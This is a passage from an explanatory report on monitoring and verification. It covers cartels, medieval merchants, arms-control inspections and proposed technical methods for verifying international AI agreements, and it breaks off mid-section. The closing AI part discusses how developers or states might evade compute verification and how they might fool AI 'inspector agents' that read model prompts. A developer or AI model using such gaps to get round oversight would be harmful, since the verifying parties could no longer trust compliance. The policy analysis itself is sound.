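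The switches between high and low rates do not show why the price wars began. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the railways and found some support for Green and Porter's theory, but also considered whether members really had given secret discounts. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that cuts in the official rate are partly explained by new railways, unexpected changes in demand and the approach of spring, when the Great Lakes opened to rival ships.

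*The JEC Revisited* compares the railways with a cartel of express delivery companies, which did not break down in the same years. The express companies were all creditors, whereas the railways had large debts, and the comparison suggests that heavy debt makes a cartel harder to sustain. So although the railways' price wars fit a theory of noisy monitoring, monitoring was probably not their only problem.

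### How sugar refiners exposed discounts

*Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) describes a cartel that improved its evidence of cheating instead of relying on the market price. In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States formed the Sugar Institute. Louis Placé, an executive at one of the firms, wrote over 500 pages of notes on the Institute's meetings in 1929 and 1930. He wrote them for about six colleagues, so he could be frank.

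The Institute required refiners to announce their prices publicly and charge every customer the same, but it did not set prices or market shares. A refiner could still hide a discount by invoicing good sugar as damaged, allowing a late payment or letting a customer leave his sugar in storage. The Institute therefore made refiners report every sale of damaged sugar, fixed the terms of the cash discount and required delivery dates. It also banned dealings with brokers who ran warehouses, because they could hide a price cut in the storage bill.

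These rules had costs beyond the money spent on monitoring. Large buyers in Buffalo wanted their sugar delivered by barge and were willing to pay the much higher rail rate for it. The Institute refused because barge deliveries might create opportunities for secret discounts. Refiners also gave up long-term contracts and quantity discounts. Still, the gap between refined and raw sugar prices rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, and the refiners' markup more than doubled. Genesove and Mullin put the markup at about three quarters of a realistic monopoly level.

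The refiners could also talk before they punished anyone, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model. One refiner accused another of cutting its price by loading barges for free, and they argued at the meeting over whether "free on board" included loading. Another time, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a refiner had made a forbidden sale, but it turned out to be part of that refiner's normal bookkeeping. Because they could examine invoices, the refiners rarely tried to infer cheating from market shares.

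Some refiners cheated. The others usually made them stop, or copied the violation until they stopped. They retaliated on a large scale, or threatened to, only in the South, where cheating was widespread. In Green and Porter's model, firms deter cheating by punishing one another even when nobody has cheated. The refiners instead tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing an innocent firm.

*The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) describes how the Institute also pooled statistics. Each refiner reported its production and deliveries to the staff, who replaced the firms' names with code letters and gave members only the totals. A refiner could work out its share of the market without seeing any rival's figures.

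Sales figures would have revealed a price-cutter sooner, but they were more sensitive. The largest refiner, which had about a quarter of the market, said its sales were nobody else's business, and three more firms stopped reporting theirs. The Institute responded by sharing the sales total only with firms that reported. But as more firms dropped out, the total revealed more about those that remained. By May 1930 only four refiners, all in the South, were still reporting, and the Institute gave up collecting sales figures. The figures had cost almost nothing to compile, so the obstacle seems to have been that reporting disclosed a firm's sales to its rivals.

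Audits caused similar trouble. The Institute hired outside firms to inspect warehouses and check refiners' stocks because members would not trust a rival's employees. One refiner barred an Institute investigator from its offices, calling him biased, and later withdrew its consent to an audit of its stocks because a competitor was not submitting to the same check. Members of the citric acid cartel also hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports.

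This monitoring could not control firms outside the Institute. Foreign refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of American consumption to 6 percent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 percent in 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers. A new law limited imports in 1934, but two years later the Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's practices.

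### What ends cartels

*What Determines Cartel Success?*, a 2006 survey by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, covers statistical studies of many cartels and detailed histories of particular industries. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and some survived for more than a decade. Cheating destroyed some of them, but entry by outsiders and failure to adapt the agreement to new conditions were bigger threats. In the industry histories, bargaining problems affected almost every cartel and ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes.

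This is strong evidence against the narrow claim that monitoring costs decide whether cooperation succeeds. Better audits do not keep out new firms or settle how to divide the market after one member has built a larger factory, which is a bargaining problem like the one on the Texas oil fields.

But the survey does not show that monitoring is unimportant. Cheating may seldom end cartels because successful ones spend so much on preventing it, as the sugar refiners did. Firms that expect poor monitoring may never form a cartel, so Fearon's warning about treaty negotiations applies here too. Stigler argued that conspiracies that avoid serious price-cutting are less likely to come to light, which would bias the record in the other direction, toward cartels that cheating destroyed. Because of these biases, the causes of recorded breakdowns are a poor measure of how often monitoring costs prevent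 cooperation.

### Merchants who shared reputations

Medieval merchants had trouble monitoring their agents abroad. A merchant in Cairo who sent goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, because the merchant was too far away to check.

The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. In papers of 1989 and 1993, he argued that they formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news of agents' conduct in their letters, and collectively refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member until he paid compensation. In one case from the 1050s, a merchant accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily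 stopped dealing with the agent.

Sharing news of theft lets merchants pay their agents less. Suppose an agent can steal 10 on top of his wage, can earn 1 a season in other work, and has a discount factor of 0.9 per season. If nobody else hears about the theft, he has an even chance each season of finding another merchant who will pay him the same wage. His employer then has to pay him at least 13.2 a season to keep him honest. If every merchant hears about it and refuses to hire him, a wage of 2.1 is enough.

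Each merchant also needs a reason to join the boycott, since a known cheat might still be a capable agent. In Greif's model, an agent whom other merchants won't hire has less future work to lose, so he needs a higher wage to stay honest. A merchant can therefore save money by hiring an agent with a good reputation. The letters cost little extra, because merchants already wrote to each other about prices and ships.

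Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They found no convincing evidence of a collective boycott in the letters, and argued that the Maghribis used courts to enforce contracts and also did business with outsiders. Greif replied that year that many of their legal examples had nothing to do with agents in long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal role in that trade.

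The evidence is hard to interpret because merchants would rarely need to carry out a boycott if the threat of one deterred cheating. A handful of boycotts could mean that the threat worked or that there was no threat. Merchants may also have relied on both courts and reputations. The Maghribis are therefore a doubtful example of trade without legal enforcement, though the arithmetic still shows why merchants would want to share news about agents.

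### A judge who keeps the records

Letters work less well among strangers. Suppose 100 merchants trade at a fair, each with a different partner every time, and each trade is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. If asking one merchant about a partner's past costs 0.05, asking all 98 others costs 4.9. Honest trade is worth only 2 more than mutual cheating, so nobody would ask them all.

Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in 1990 how a judge could replace most of these enquiries, even if he had no power to seize anyone's goods. Their model has five steps, here with illustrative prices:

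1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge 0.2 to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment against him. Both partners learn who has asked.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. If both asked and one cheated, the victim can complain to the judge, at a cost of 0.5.
4. The judge establishes what happened and orders the cheat to pay the victim 3.
5. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the debt. Anyone who later asks about him will learn of it and will not deal with him honestly.

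A merchant pays the 0.2 fee even if he expects to find a clean record. If he doesn't ask about his partner's record, he loses the right to complain, and his partner knows this and cheats. He then gets at most 1 from the trade, compared with 2.8 if he pays and both deal honestly. Each merchant therefore has a reason to check his partner's record, because the fee gives him the right to complain as well as information.

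A victim complains because he spends 0.5 points to receive 3. The cheat pays the judgment because refusing would save him 3 points now but lose him 1.8 in every later trade. At a discount factor of 0.9 from one trade to the next, those later losses are worth 16.2. Because he will have to pay, a trader who cheats keeps only 2 of the 5 points he makes on the trade, which is less than the 3 he would have made by dealing honestly.

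Any judgment between 2 and 16.2 would work with these numbers. The enquiry fee could rise to about 1.78 before the system failed, the same limit found earlier for two partners who always detect each other's cheating. So the judge helps by keeping the cost of monitoring below that limit, since one record serves every later partner, rather than by raising the limit. He tells a merchant only whether a partner owes an unpaid judgment. Similarly, a paid evaluator whom several AI companies trusted could save them duplicate checks.

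The judge also needs a reason to be honest. He could sell a clean record to a cheat, or threaten to invent a debt unless a merchant paid him. Milgrom, North and Weingast extend the model to include bribery, and in this version the judge refuses bribes if accepting them would lose him enough future business. This works only if merchants can find out that he has been dishonest, so somebody still has to monitor the judge.

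Their historical example was the Champagne fairs, where merchants from Italy and Flanders met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie objected in 2012 that the rulers of Champagne ran courts at the fairs and could enforce the courts' decisions. If so, merchants who cheated risked court enforcement as well as a bad record, and the fairs do not show that shared records were enough without a state.

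## When inspection reveals too much: arms control

Most of the sugar refiners eventually refused to share their sales figures with rivals. States that are considering limiting their weapons have a similar problem with more at stake, because an inspector who comes to count missiles may also learn how to destroy them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control and helps explain why states spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016.

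Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the cost of paying and equipping inspectors, which they consider negligible compared with the cost of weapons or war. Inspections could in theory be expensive enough to prevent a deal, but they suspect this is rare. In their account, the main obstacle is the information that inspections disclose. Inspections have to reveal enough to show whether a state is arming, but not so much that they put it in danger. They call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

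### A model of arming and inspection

In the model, two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. One of them may arm in secret. The other, the watcher, can respond by building weapons of its own or by attacking. Suppose the prize is worth 100 in total, and that without a deal the states end up in an arms race that leaves the watcher with 50 and the other state with 20, and wastes the remaining 30. (These numbers are only illustrative, and they ignore discounting because the rounds are short.)

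In a deal, the watcher offers the other state a larger share, *D*, in return for not arming. A round of secret arming costs that state 2 and has a one-in-five chance of producing new weapons, which would raise its share to 80. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability *p* and the arms race begins. Otherwise the deal continues. The state therefore keeps the agreement if

*D* ≥ −2 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × [20*p* + (1 − *p*)*D*].

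The watcher will offer at most 50, because it can get the other 50 from the arms race. With *D* = 50, the condition holds if *p* is at least one in six. This is the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies already detect arming that often, the states can make a deal without inspections. The requirement is stricter when a state can arm quickly or would gain a lot from new weapons. A ban on nuclear weapons, for instance, needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden weapons matter more when a state is supposed to have none.

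Now suppose satellites and spies detect only 10 percent of attempts. The state can let inspectors in, but what they see will help the watcher if the deal breaks down. The watcher will then offer the state less, because it must get at least as much from the deal as from exploiting what it has learned. But the state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth −2 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 30, so it won't accept less. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the watcher would rather exploit the information than offer a share the state would accept.

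The table compares two kinds of inspection. If the deal breaks down, each extra ten percentage points of detection gives the watcher 3 more points under the first kind and 10 more under the second. The inspected state loses the same number of points until it has none left. After that, the watcher still gains because what it learns lets it respond more effectively, which reduces the 30 points that an arms race would waste.

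| Chance of detection | Inspections reveal little: share the state needs | Inspections reveal little: most the watcher will offer | Inspections reveal a lot: share the state needs | Inspections reveal a lot: most the watcher will offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no inspections) | 56 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| 20% | 46 | 47 | 43 | 40 |
| 30% | 39 | 44 | 32 | 30 |
| 40% | 34 | 41 | 30 | 20 |

When inspections reveal little, a deal is possible at any detection probability between about 19 and 77 percent. Above that range, even these inspections expose too much. No level of openness makes a deal possible when inspections reveal a lot, because the watching state's best offer is always less than the other state needs.

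Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even without perfect detection. This would be true even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. If the monitoring state detected cheating immediately, the two would have the same arms race they would have had without a deal, so neither would be worse off for having signed. However, this assumes that the monitoring state stays as ready to respond as it was before the deal.

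Without a deal, everyone knows the state is arming, but it still keeps inspectors out because letting them in would only weaken it. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state has forbidden weapons.

### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It might have avoided years of sanctions, air strikes and the 2003 invasion by letting the United States verify the suspension, but it repeatedly obstructed the inspectors.

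American intelligence could not determine without inspections whether Iraq had weapons programmes. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Inspectors discovered the concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. So when analysts found little direct evidence of weapons programmes in 2002, they assumed that Iraq was hiding them well.

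Thorough inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from assassins. The United States was meanwhile helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Coe and Vaynman, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security.

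Money was not the main obstacle to inspecting Iraq. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost despite an insurgency. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspections is better than the evidence that they would have prevented the war. The American government was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have invaded even with proof that he had no weapons, especially if it suspected that he would rearm later.

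### From battleships to satellites

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it long before it was finished. The British Admiralty admitted that small excesses in tonnage might go unnoticed, but did not think they would matter much.

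The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Factories that built passenger planes could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army. Checking such limits would have required inspectors. Allied inspectors had monitored Germany closely after the First World War, and even the French, who wanted to be strict with Germany, accepted that this had worked.

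Britain opposed inspections of its own forces because it had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop relying on that promise if they discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

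The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have made violations easier to see. Japanese villages did something similar when they closed the common mountain to everyone on certain days. But for a modern economy, the economic loss from giving up motor vehicles might have outweighed the benefits of arms control. The naval treaties were easy to monitor, but Germany and Japan still abandoned them in the 1930s after political changes at home.

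Both superpowers recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In 1951, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union rejected most proposals for inspections on its territory, calling them a cover for spying. But in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame (Coe and Vaynman, online appendix).

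In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles and other nuclear delivery systems. The talks failed, partly because neither side wanted the inspections that a freeze required. By 1972, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, and the two countries limited both in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) without sending inspectors. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could not count the missiles.

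Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, but other conditions had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, whereas by the 1970s the two were roughly equal. Soviet missiles had also moved from launch pads that looked like those for space rockets into silos that analysts could easily recognise. The comparison therefore supports their theory but does not show how much of the change was due to monitoring.

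### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles that satellites could not reliably count because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. When talks began in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and could learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect the Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

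One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the missile's canister. Inspectors could therefore recognise a banned missile without learning the technical details of a permitted one. The Soviet side still complained later that the scanner had recorded images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

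The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection:

1. Baseline inspections checked the numbers of missiles and launchers that each side had declared.
2. Elimination inspections observed their destruction.
3. Close-out inspections confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity.
4. Short-notice inspections checked sites with little warning.
5. Portal monitoring kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one factory on each side.

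The scanner reduced the disclosure cost, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would suggest, but Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. In August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, told the Politburo that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the forces were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that the generals were protecting their reputations more than the country's security, and inspections would also help Mikhail Gorbachev monitor his own military. Domestic politics therefore probably helped make the treaty possible, though the leaders' view of the trade-off had also changed.

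### How New START lost its inspections

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two sides also exchanged data and inspected each other's nuclear bases at short notice, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that they carried out eighteen inspections a year before the pandemic.

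Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The model would predict something close to this, since an enemy's knowledge of a nuclear base is more dangerous when war with that enemy seems more likely. But Putin may also have wanted to put pressure on Washington, and we cannot tell from his public explanation which motive mattered more.

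The limits lasted longer than the inspections. Russia promised to keep to them, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said that American intelligence could tell whether it was complying. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that the United States accused Russia of violating the inspection rules but never of breaking the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

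In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the American official Thomas DiNanno argues that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, given China's growing arsenal and Russia's many short-range weapons. China refused to join talks because its arsenal was much smaller. So the war in Ukraine seems to have prevented inspections from resuming, but the limits lapsed mainly because of a dispute over which countries and weapons a new treaty should cover. In late September 2026, there was still no replacement, and a Kremlin spokesman said talks were overdue (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

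### Technologies with civilian uses

Many military technologies also have civilian uses. When outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian use, inspectors have to look more closely. If armed forces and industry also use the technology widely, a closer look will reveal many other secrets.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from a country's armed forces, so a visit reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many countries accept inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. During the negotiations, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not object that inspections would expose the country's defences.

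Checking for work on the bomb itself is harder. The necessary explosives tests are small and look like ordinary military testing, so inspectors might have to visit many military bases. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why Iran's later nuclear deal with the United States and other powers provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly carried out such tests.

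Tanks and combat aircraft are easier to recognise, but they are stationed alongside many other weapons. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe therefore restricted when and where inspectors could go.

Spacecraft, like many AI systems, are widely used, and it is hard to tell military ones from civilian ones. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

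### When better sensors make agreement harder

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman examines how new technology might affect this trade-off. Better satellites can help because they photograph a country's bases from outside its territory, with or without a treaty, so using the images to check compliance exposes nothing new. Commercial satellites also let a government publish evidence of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can see.

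Sensors inside the country are riskier. The host can control where a fixed camera points and how sharp its pictures are. It can choose where a human inspector goes, but it can't control what she notices or remembers. A drone could secretly change course, and its owner might not want to reveal how it works, even to prove that it won't. AI makes it harder to judge which details are safe to reveal, because software might combine several harmless-looking ones into something useful. Vaynman therefore expects better satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely. Most of this is a forecast, since only satellites had a long record in arms control when she wrote.

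The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, shows that even familiar sensors can cause suspicion. Both sides agreed on the equipment and could see the flight paths. Yet when the United States left in 2020, one argument for leaving was that Russia had used the flights to study American infrastructure.

Some equipment is designed to report less than it measures. Researchers have worked on devices that could confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design, and others are looking for ways to check whether AI companies keep their commitments without exposing their models. A third party can also inspect everything but report only whether a state complied, much as the Sugar Institute's staff gave members only the totals. But states have to trust the third party to report violations and keep their secrets, and the CIA's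 infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

### Other reasons why arms control is rare

Earlier writers often blamed domestic politics for failed agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that supporters and opponents of arms control disagreed mainly about how likely cheating was and how much it would matter. Without the trade-off, they argue, governments could have accepted enough inspection to satisfy the most sceptical faction. This explains opposition from people who sincerely feared cheating, but not from those who wanted more weapons or political advantage and would have raised new objections once inspections were good enough. It can be hard to tell the two groups apart by their public arguments.

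Another explanation is that states hope to gain superiority over their rivals. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement that allows it more weapons than its rival. But their model cannot show how hard it would be to get the rival to accept being weaker, because the watcher makes an offer that the other state can only accept or reject, and both know what each would get without a deal. In Fearon's model, states can argue for years over terms that both would prefer to no agreement. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such disputes and the cost of inspectors, so it can show that disclosure alone is enough to prevent a deal, but not that disclosure prevents more deals than bargaining does.

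Their cases have a similar limit. The arms races they examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but states also had other reasons to arm, so this figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. Still, they study failed negotiations as well as treaties, which reduces the bias Fearon warned about.

The bias is harder to avoid in compliance records. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance with treaties may show only that states sign agreements that require little change in their behavior. Suppose one country would have deployed 1,600 warheads without a treaty and another would have deployed 3,000. If both keep to a limit of 1,550, they have perfect records, but the first has given up only 50 warheads and the second 1,450. The first had little reason to cheat even without monitoring,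 so its record is almost no evidence of whether monitoring works.

States also select which weapons to limit by treaty. If they mostly limit weapons that satellites can count, violations will be rare partly because nobody signed the treaties that would have been hard to monitor. A better test of a treaty is to compare what its members did with what they would have done without it. The naval treaties pass this test to some extent, because the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade while they continued to build other weapons.

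The end of New START may provide another test. The United States and Russia could each quickly add hundreds of warheads to their deployed missiles. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each may do so because it fears the other will. A rapid increase would suggest that the treaty's limits had restrained them. But it would not show whether the limits or the inspections had mattered more, because the inspections had stopped six years earlier.

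## Technical methods for verifying AI commitments and what they cost

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos in 1972 because a silo has only one use. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an inspector has to get closer to the developer's code, its customers' data and the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy.

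Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Thousands of chips are harder to hide than code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's job into four tasks:

1. Check that the developer did the work it declared.
2. Check that the declared work follows the rules.
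3. Check that the declared data centres did nothing else.
4. Check that there are no undeclared data centres.

A cheat will choose the violation the verifier is least likely to catch. Suppose a verifier would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 percent of the time. The detection probability that matters for deterrence is about 20 percent, and spending more on checking declarations won't raise it.

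### What each promise requires

A state that promises to declare all its compute can hand over a list of its chips, with their owners and locations. Inspectors can visit a random sample of the sites and count the chips. This shows that the list is accurate, but not that it is complete. The other promises depend on completeness too, because a developer could follow the rules in its declared data centres and break them in undeclared ones.

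A limit on training usually caps the number of calculations used to train one model. The verifier has to add up what the chips did and show that too little chip time was left for a forbidden run. If power meters and job records account for the work of 100,000 chips to within 2 percent, as many as 2,000 chips could be doing something else.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest a cruder rule that is easier to check. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run, and the inspectors would not need to see any code. As with the closed mountain in the Japanese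 villages, the rule would prevent some harmless uses.

When a developer promises to run agreed safety tests, others need evidence that it tested the same model it uses. The tester wants to keep the questions secret, so that nobody can train the model to pass, and the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used security features in chips to run confidential tests, in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But a secure test of the right model can still miss a danger. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, from March 2026, warns that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

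The last promise is to limit automated AI research, in which AI models build better models. Counting calculations reveals little about this, because a permitted model on a declared chip might be writing code for a customer or for its own successor. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, treats forbidden uses of permitted models as the hardest violation to catch. Somebody has to read the model's prompts and answers and judge whether they count as AI research. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could do the reading, although a developer might find ways to fool them.

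Verifying a limit on automated research probably reveals the most sensitive information, since the records include the company's unpublished research, and also leaves the most room for error. Checking that a declaration of compute is complete probably takes the most money and access, because the search for undeclared compute has no natural end.

### How the methods compare

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification methods and say each could in principle cover all four tasks. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one relying on taps that record network traffic and the other on sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and searches for hidden sites are only supplements, because a determined state could evade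 them.

The table groups these methods and adds cryptographic proofs. The times it lists for inspections and for devices on or beside chips are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. The device estimates assume that somebody does the development work, but Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Much of the wait for these devices therefore probably still remains. The entries for resources and disclosure are rough because nobody has tried most of the methods at full scale.

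| Method | Resources | Disclosure | Main errors | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Low for images; sensors might number in the millions | Low | Miss hidden sites; give only a rough idea of what chips are doing | Images now; sensors need research |
| Chip counts and inspections | Inspectors, cameras and records for millions of chips | Moderate: access to buildings but not code | Miss chips that never entered the records | Under a year |
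| Whistleblowers and interviews | Low | Moderate: staff may reveal too much | Miss small, loyal teams | Now, with some preparation |
| Devices on or beside chips | High: new chips, or an added device for each old one | Low if secure, high if not | Hidden flaws that a cheat could exploit | At least two years on chips; two to three beside them |
| Network taps and recomputation | About 1 percent of the data centre's cost for taps, plus guards and test equipment | Low by design | Faults that look like cheating | Most parts exist; the whole system is untested |
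| Cryptographic proofs | Hundreds of times more computing for each check, or more | Very low | Rounding differences | Possible for small models; unproven for the largest |

Whistleblowers and interviews are cheap, but their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. With a team of 20, it would be 18 percent, and it would be lower still if the state picked them for loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, so a project that broke a limit on automated research could also have fewer people who might report the violation.

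Methods that rely on the chips themselves could be hacked. With *secure boot*, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a log of its work. With *confidential computing*, two parties can feed secret data into an agreed program on a chip and see only the result. Both technologies exist, but they would have to withstand the best hackers a rival state could hire. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

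Scale is also a problem, because the largest training runs use thousands of chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier finding that confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, although the chip designer Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this.

With a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, engineers would attach a small secure processor to each existing AI chip instead of replacing the chip, and seal both in a case that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could confirm the chip's location, compare its memory with the declared job, or control which other chips it connects to. Because the processor could be much slower than the AI chip, it could also be simpler and easier to secure. But a device that can block forbidden work might also let a rival disable a country's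 chips in a crisis. Some designs reduce this risk by requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### What a cryptographic proof costs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. It took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). Running the pass without the proof takes the same kind of chip less than a second. Another system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with only 81 million weights.

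Proving every request would therefore be impossible, but proving a sample might be affordable. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Another 100 chips producing proofs at zkLLM's speed could check about 11,000 of those requests. If all of the checked requests pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the total broke the rules.

That still allows nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day, which might be enough for a serious research programme. A month of clean audits would reduce the limit to roughly 150,000 a day. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, but this extrapolates well beyond the models zkLLM's developers tested.

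Standard proofs of this kind also reveal the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. They work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round decimals as they calculate, so a proof may not reproduce the chip's exact output.

### Recomputing a random sample

Cankaya keeps proofs as a second plan, for when they become cheaper. His first plan records everything that passes in and out of a group of chips and later reruns a small part of the work:

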